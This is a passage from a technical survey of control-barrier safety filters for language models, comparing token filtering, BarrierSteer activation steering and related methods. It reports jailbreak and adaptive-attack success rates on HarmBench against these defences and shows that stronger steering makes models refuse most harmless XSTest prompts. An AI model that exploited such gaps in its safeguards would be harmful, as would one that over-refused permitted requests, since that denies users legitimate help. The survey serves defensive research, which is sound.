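The required change also depends on the prefix. If only 1% of the probability is on tokens that pass, subtracting 10 from the failing tokens' logits leaves a 0.45% chance of a failing token at that step, about 100 times the earlier figure. When d reaches about 104, e^(−d) is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the computer rounds it to zero, which removes the failing tokens. Soft reweighting makes much smaller changes. In the five-token example, λ = 4.9 moves the best and worst tokens' logits apart by only 3.9.

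Many decoders already remove unlikely tokens, for example by keeping only the K most likely. This sets some probabilities to zero, but it selects tokens by probability instead of safety. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) describes the same limitation for text quality, where no probability threshold can remove a bad token and keep a less likely good one. Always taking the most likely token avoids random draws, but that token may still violate the barrier condition.

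Logits are continuous, so gradients over them exist. If Q is the current distribution, raising the logit of token t changes the average next score at the rate

Q(t)·(h(x ⊕ t) − average next score).

But the decoder must score every token to calculate the average. It can then remove or reweight tokens directly with the formulas from the earlier sections, so using the gradient saves no work.

### Why activations give coarser control

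The last step before the softmax computes the logits by multiplying the final activation by a matrix that contains one vector for each token. In Llama 3 8B, the activation has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. At least 124,000 of the token vectors are therefore weighted sums of the others, so their logits can't change independently.

Suppose the vector for "clumsy" were exactly halfway between those for "awkward" and "slow". Any change to the final activation would then change the logit of "clumsy" by the average of the changes to the other two. You couldn't lower it by 10 and leave both others unchanged, but a token filter can remove only "clumsy". Changing an earlier layer doesn't avoid the problem, because its effect still has to pass through the 4,096 numbers of the final activation.

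*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) identified this limit, which applies to ordinary language models as well as safety filters. A model whose activations have too few dimensions can't reproduce every possible set of next-token distributions, however it is trained. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that with two or more dimensions, the limit doesn't prevent a model from giving the right token the highest probability. Activation steering is therefore less restricted when the decoder always takes the most likely token than when it samples.

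In return, activations allow useful gradients. If a small neural network scores the activation, one backward pass through that network computes how to adjust all 4,096 numbers to raise the score. The program doesn't have to try candidate tokens, so it does no extra work when most of them are bad.

The operator must be able to read and change activations while the model runs, which normally means hosting the model. The score is also specific to one model and one layer, so each new model needs new training data. Miyaoka and Inoue emphasise that their token filter doesn't need access to the model's parameters, and that the operator can keep the same sentiment classifier when changing models. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) controls the vectors that represent the prompt, adjusting them according to their effect on the output. It doesn't change decoding,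 so it doesn't need logits, but it does need an interface that accepts these vectors instead of text.

### BarrierSteer

Tran and colleagues built the most developed barrier method for activations, BarrierSteer. By default, four small neural networks, trained on labels copied from whole responses, score the model's activation at layer 20. If any score is negative, BarrierSteer changes the activation before the model computes the remaining layers.

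To apply a continuous-time barrier condition, Tran and colleagues treat the activations of successive tokens as positions of a moving point. Let z be the current activation, z₀ the previous token's, and v = z − z₀ the movement between them. They assume that the control u sets the velocity of the point directly, dz/dt = u, and that each token takes one unit of time. For one barrier with score b(z), they look for the u closest to v that satisfies

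∇b(z)·u + a·b(z) ≥ 0,

where ∇b(z) is the gradient of the score and a, which the paper writes as α, is the steering strength. The model then continues from z′ = z₀ + u instead of z.

Only movement along the gradient helps to meet this condition, so the smallest correction has no other component:

u = v + λ·∇b(z), where λ = max(0, −∇b(z)·v − a·b(z))/‖∇b(z)‖².

This closed form makes BarrierSteer fast. SaP, the most similar earlier method, uses linear boundaries and searches for each correction by gradient descent. The BarrierSteer paper's formula uses a bracket that the paper elsewhere defines as the positive part. With that definition, the correction would be zero exactly when the condition fails, so an implementation has to keep the negative part instead.

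A first-order approximation shows what the correction does. When λ is positive, the new score is

b(z′) ≈ b(z) − ∇b(z)·v − a·b(z) ≈ b(z₀) − a·b(z).

Since b(z) is negative, this is the previous token's score plus a fraction a of the current shortfall. If the score has just fallen from 0.10 to −0.20, the correction raises it to about 0.102 for a = 0.01 and to 0.30 for a = 1. If the score was already −0.20 one token earlier, the same values of a give −0.198 and 0. The strength a therefore matters much more when the reply was unsafe from the start than when a safe text has just turned unsafe.

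In BarrierSteer, a larger a means stronger steering because the method acts only outside the safe set. Inside the set, a larger a would let the barrier value fall faster.

### What the theorem covers

Tran and colleagues prove that the correction satisfies the continuous-time condition. They conclude that an activation in the safe set stays there and that one outside it approaches the set exponentially. They call the theorem local because it relies on the assumed dynamics being accurate for a single step.

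Even with exact dynamics, one finite step can break the guarantee. For example, a one-dimensional activation z with the score b(z) = 1 − z² is safe between −1 and 1. At z = 0.9 the score is 0.19 and its slope is −1.8, so for a = 1 the condition allows an outward velocity of up to 0.19/1.8 ≈ 0.106. A controller that acted continuously would slow down as z approached 1 and never cross it, but a full unit-time step at the initial velocity ends at about 1.006, outside the safe set.

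BarrierSteer never uses the first half of the theorem, because the algorithm changes an activation only when at least one of its scores is negative. The first correction therefore comes only after the text has left the safe set, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one correction may not bring it back.

The correction also doesn't determine the next state, because the edited activation still passes through the remaining layers, the decoder picks a token, and the model computes a new activation for that token. The assumed dynamics omit these steps. A token filter, by contrast, can check the exact prefix that each token would produce. Tran and colleagues write that later layers and decoding can still produce unsafe text from an activation that their classifier labels safe, and that BarrierSteer has no worst-case guarantee.

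*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) models part of what BarrierSteer leaves out by approximating each layer as a linear function. It uses these approximations to plan corrections at every layer for the latest token. BarrierSteer changes only one layer, but the paper cites evidence that steering works best when it acts on all of them.

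### Merging barriers into one score

With several barriers, the smallest correction must satisfy several conditions at once. Solving this problem exactly is slow, so BarrierSteer normally merges the scores b₁, …, b_n into one:

B(z) = −(1/κ)·ln(Σ exp(−κ·b_i(z))), summed over all n barriers.

B is a smooth version of the minimum, at most ln(n)/κ below the smallest score and never above it. The main experiments use four barriers and κ = 100, so the gap is at most 0.014.

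Tran and colleagues also trained a separate barrier for each of 14 categories of harm, including fraud, violence and hate speech, and tested them on Qwen2-1.5B. The unmodified model gave harmful responses to 22.8% of the test prompts. This rate averaged 4.7% with a single barrier, and was 1.8% with an exact solution for all 14 and 0.9% with the merged score. They conclude that separately trained barriers combine well.

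The exact solution supports this conclusion, but the merged score's low rate is partly due to the choice of κ. At κ = 0.01, the value used in this experiment, B is about 264 below the average of the 14 scores. Unless the scores are in the hundreds, B is strongly negative even for a safe activation. When a single barrier triggers the steering, the program therefore corrects for an enormous artificial shortfall. Tran and colleagues' test of different values of κ fits this explanation.

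| κ | Gap when all 14 scores are equal | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 264 | 0.86% |
| 0.1 | 26 | 0.89% |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 1.61% |
| 1 | 2.6 | 4.26% |
| 5 | 0.53 | 9.02% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 7.59% |

When B is close to the true minimum, the 14 merged barriers do worse than a single barrier does on average. The experiment did not measure how useful the responses were, but a test on Gemma-2-9B suggests that lowering κ makes them less useful. With four barriers and a = 0.2, lowering κ from 100 to 1 reduced the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 71 to 44.

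### Results against attacks

The main experiments used HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful requests with attack methods meant to make a model comply. Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on responses to 320 of the requests, about 2.75 million activations per model, and tested them on the other 80. The training and test prompts came from the same nine attack methods. The test added a tenth, adaptive attack, which searches for a successful prompt while the defence is running.

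| Model | Nine attacks, undefended | Nine attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, undefended | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50% | 0.00% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19% | 0.83% | 74% | 19.60% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.06% | 1.28% | 72% | 1.60% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89% | 0.66% | 62% | 24.80% |

This is a large improvement against the nine known attacks. SaP, trained on the same data, let through 23.9% of attacks on Ministral-8B. The way BarrierSteer calculates its correction also matters. When Tran and colleagues used their barriers only to decide when to apply a fixed correction on Gemma-2-9B, at least 12.5% of the attacks succeeded.

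The results against adaptive attacks are much less consistent. On Gemma-2-9B, the 53% attack success rate has a standard deviation of 23 points over five runs, and at the other six steering strengths the attack succeeded 64% to 73% of the time, about as often as without a defence. On Llama 2 7B, BarrierSteer stopped nearly all adaptive attacks. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt did too, but with the reminder the model refused many more harmless requests.

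The rows of the table use different steering strengths. The paper gives a = 0.01 for all of them, but only the Qwen row matches the paper's detailed results for 0.01, and the other three match those for 0.1. The difference is large for Ministral-8B, where at 0.01 the nine attacks succeeded 8.57% of the time and the adaptive attack 61%.

All these tests used the most likely token at every step, so they don't measure how often random sampling would draw a harmful token that steering makes less likely but can't remove. A clear refusal and a meaningless answer also count the same in the attack success rate, since neither is harmful.

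### How steering strength affects ordinary use

Tran and colleagues measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as questions about how to kill a computer process. They measured usefulness with MMLU and with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the results for Qwen2-1.5B as percentages.

| Strength a | Nine attacks | Adaptive attack | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
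|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 23.89 | 62.00 | 27.60 | 55.69 | 24.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 56.80 | 28.00 | 55.72 | 13.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 24.80 | 29.44 | 55.65 | 12.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 12.67 | 60.13 | 50.24 | 12.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 4.67 | 66.53 | 45.94 | 11.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 1.33 | 69.73 | 43.59 | 10.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 9.33 | 74.13 | 40.45 | 9.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 2.67 | 76.93 | 37.80 | 7.25 |

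Even the weakest setting stops almost all of the nine known attacks. The first-order approximation predicts this if replies usually start out safe, because any positive a then cancels the fall into the unsafe region. Stopping the adaptive attack takes a stronger correction. At a = 0.3, the attack succeeds only 1.3% of the time, but the model also refuses 70% of harmless prompts and loses 12 points on MMLU. The best compromise for this model is a = 0.01, where a quarter of adaptive attacks still succeed.

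Tran and colleagues report that BarrierSteer preserves usefulness, and on three of the four models the MMLU and GSM8K scores changed by less than two points. On the fourth, Qwen2-1.5B, the GSM8K score fell by almost half, from 24.94 to 12.95 at a = 0.01. It was already that low at a = 0.001, while the MMLU score did not change. SaP and two methods that use a fixed steering direction also scored between 12.43 and 13.12 on GSM8K with this model. Because these methods apply such different corrections, their similar scores suggest a common cause, perhaps in the evaluation program, but the paper doesn't explain them.

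### Searching for a correction by sampling

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, steer activations in discrete time. They add a control u to the current activation z and let the model produce the next one, so they don't assume that the control sets a velocity. Their score forecasts the lowest rating an offensive-language classifier will give the text if the model keeps choosing the most likely token. When the forecast falls to a threshold, the program draws random changes of limited size and applies the one with the best forecast. This needs no gradient, but even the best change drawn may have a forecast below the threshold.

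They tested the method on prompts to which five unmodified models had responded offensively. The better of their two versions made between 54% and 85% of these responses inoffensive, compared with 12% to 40% for SaP. The same classifier supplied the training data and judged the results, so the test doesn't show whether people would find the new responses inoffensive.

The responses also became less relevant to the prompt. On Qwen2-1.5B, the similarity in meaning between prompt and response was 0.47, compared with 0.56 for SaP. In one example, Llama 2 7B was given the prompt "Regardless of your current feelings, how would". Without steering, it wrote about a child who had been raped. With steering, it generated a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

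### Steering through the first token

Another line of theoretical work controls only the first token's activation. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* treats the passage through the model's layers as continuous motion, with depth in place of time, and a controller adjusts that activation along the way. The attention mechanism, which lets tokens influence each other, carries the effect to the last token, from which the model predicts the next word.

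The control affects the score only indirectly, because moving the first token changes the velocity of the last token's activation but not its position at that moment. The object with limited acceleration in the first section had the same problem. The paper therefore uses a second-order barrier condition, which constrains a combination of the score and its rate of change. It proves that a suitable control exists for almost every choice of the model's attention weights, if the score has a nonzero gradient wherever the filter may have to act. However, the controller may need to make arbitrarily large changes.

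The method requires a changed model architecture, and the paper doesn't design a controller or report experiments. An ordinary decoder also stores its computations for earlier tokens to avoid repeating them. Changing the first token's activation would make the stored results for later tokens out of date, because they depend on it.

Singh and colleagues extended this model in October 2026 to keep the score above a fixed margin ε. They use the function

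W(h) = ln(h/(h − ε)),

which grows without limit as the score h falls towards ε. For ε = 0.1, W is 0.41 at h = 0.3, 2.4 at h = 0.11, and 4.6 at h = 0.101. By limiting how W changes, the controller pushes the score back towards a target level above the margin. They prove that the score never falls below its starting value or the target, whichever is lower, as long as the system remains in a region where the control can affect the score. The starting score must be above the margin and must not be falling too fast. Part of the margin can also cover the difference between a classifier without usable gradients and a smooth copy of it.

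Their simulation used two tokens moving on a circle, with ε = 0.1 and a target of 0.3. Across 150 trials, the median lowest score was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with the ordinary barrier filter. The score never became negative with either filter, but in 1.3% of trials with the new one it fell below the margin, which the theorem rules out in continuous time. Singh and colleagues suggest that this happened because the simulation updated the control only at intervals. Average control effort was 24.2 with the new filter and 0.43 with the ordinary one.

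Singh and colleagues also deliberately disturbed the control. At a disturbance of 0.10, the score became negative in 55% of trials with the ordinary filter and 18% with the new one. At 0.20, the rates were 78% and 65%, so the margin helps mainly against small disturbances. They make no claims about deployed language models and leave a test on a pretrained model to future work.

### Time per token

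Miyaoka and Inoue measured the average time per token, while Tran and colleagues timed a whole set of responses to harmful requests.

| Method | Model | Without filter | With filter | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF-LLM, γ = 0.4 | Llama 3 8B | 0.114 s per token | 0.137 s per token | 20% |
| CBF-LLM, γ = 1 | Llama 3 8B | 0.114 s per token | 0.548 s per token | 381% |
| BarrierSteer | Qwen2-1.5B | 35.3 s in total | 39.4 s in total | 12% |
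| SaP | Qwen2-1.5B | 35.3 s in total | 102.1 s in total | 189% |

BarrierSteer added 2.40 milliseconds per steered token, and CBF-LLM with γ = 0.4 added 23 milliseconds to every token. This roughly tenfold difference can't be attributed to steering activations alone, because the experiments used different models, classifiers and tasks. Tran and colleagues used an Nvidia H200, a powerful data-centre processor, while Miyaoka and Inoue don't name their hardware. The BarrierSteer figure also excludes the time spent checking tokens that needed no correction.

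A token filter slows down when many candidates fail. CBF-LLM checked about 46 tokens for each one it wrote at γ = 0.4, and about 380 at γ = 1. BarrierSteer's running time depends instead on the number and size of its barriers. In a test with smaller networks, going from 4 to 60 barriers raised the time per steered token from 1.3 to 8.8 milliseconds with the merged score, and from 25 to 275 milliseconds with the exact solution.

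Karnik and Bansal's sampling method was also faster than gradient descent. On Qwen2-1.5B it took about 0.8 seconds per response, compared with 1.6 for SaP and 3.0 for RE-Control, another method that improves activations step by step.

### Matching the input to the task

A token filter is the best choice when a single token can cause harm, as with a password, or when the operator can access the next-token probabilities but not the activations. Steering activations suits an operator who hosts the model, wants to change the general direction of a response with little extra computation, and doesn't need certainty about any particular word.

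An operator could also combine activation steering with a token filter. The filter works worst when nearly all candidates are bad, because most of the candidates that pass are then ones the classifier misjudged. Steering the activations first could raise the share of good candidates, and the filter could then enforce the barrier condition exactly. None of the experiments above tested this combination.

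| | Removing tokens | Finite logit changes | Changing activations | Steering the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Next-token probabilities | Next-token logits or probabilities | Activations while the model runs | A changed architecture |
| Main cost per step | One score per candidate token | One score per candidate token | Scoring the activation, plus a gradient or a search | Derivatives through the model |
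| Useful gradients | No | No, direct formulas exist | Yes | Yes, for a smooth score |
| Can rule out a token | Yes | No | No | No |
| What the guarantee is about | The score of every prefix, if some token always passes | The average next score | The activation's score, for one small step | The last token's score in a continuous-time model |
| Main weakness | Dead ends and slow searches | Unsafe tokens remain possible | Later layers and token choice lie outside the guarantee | No test on a real language model |
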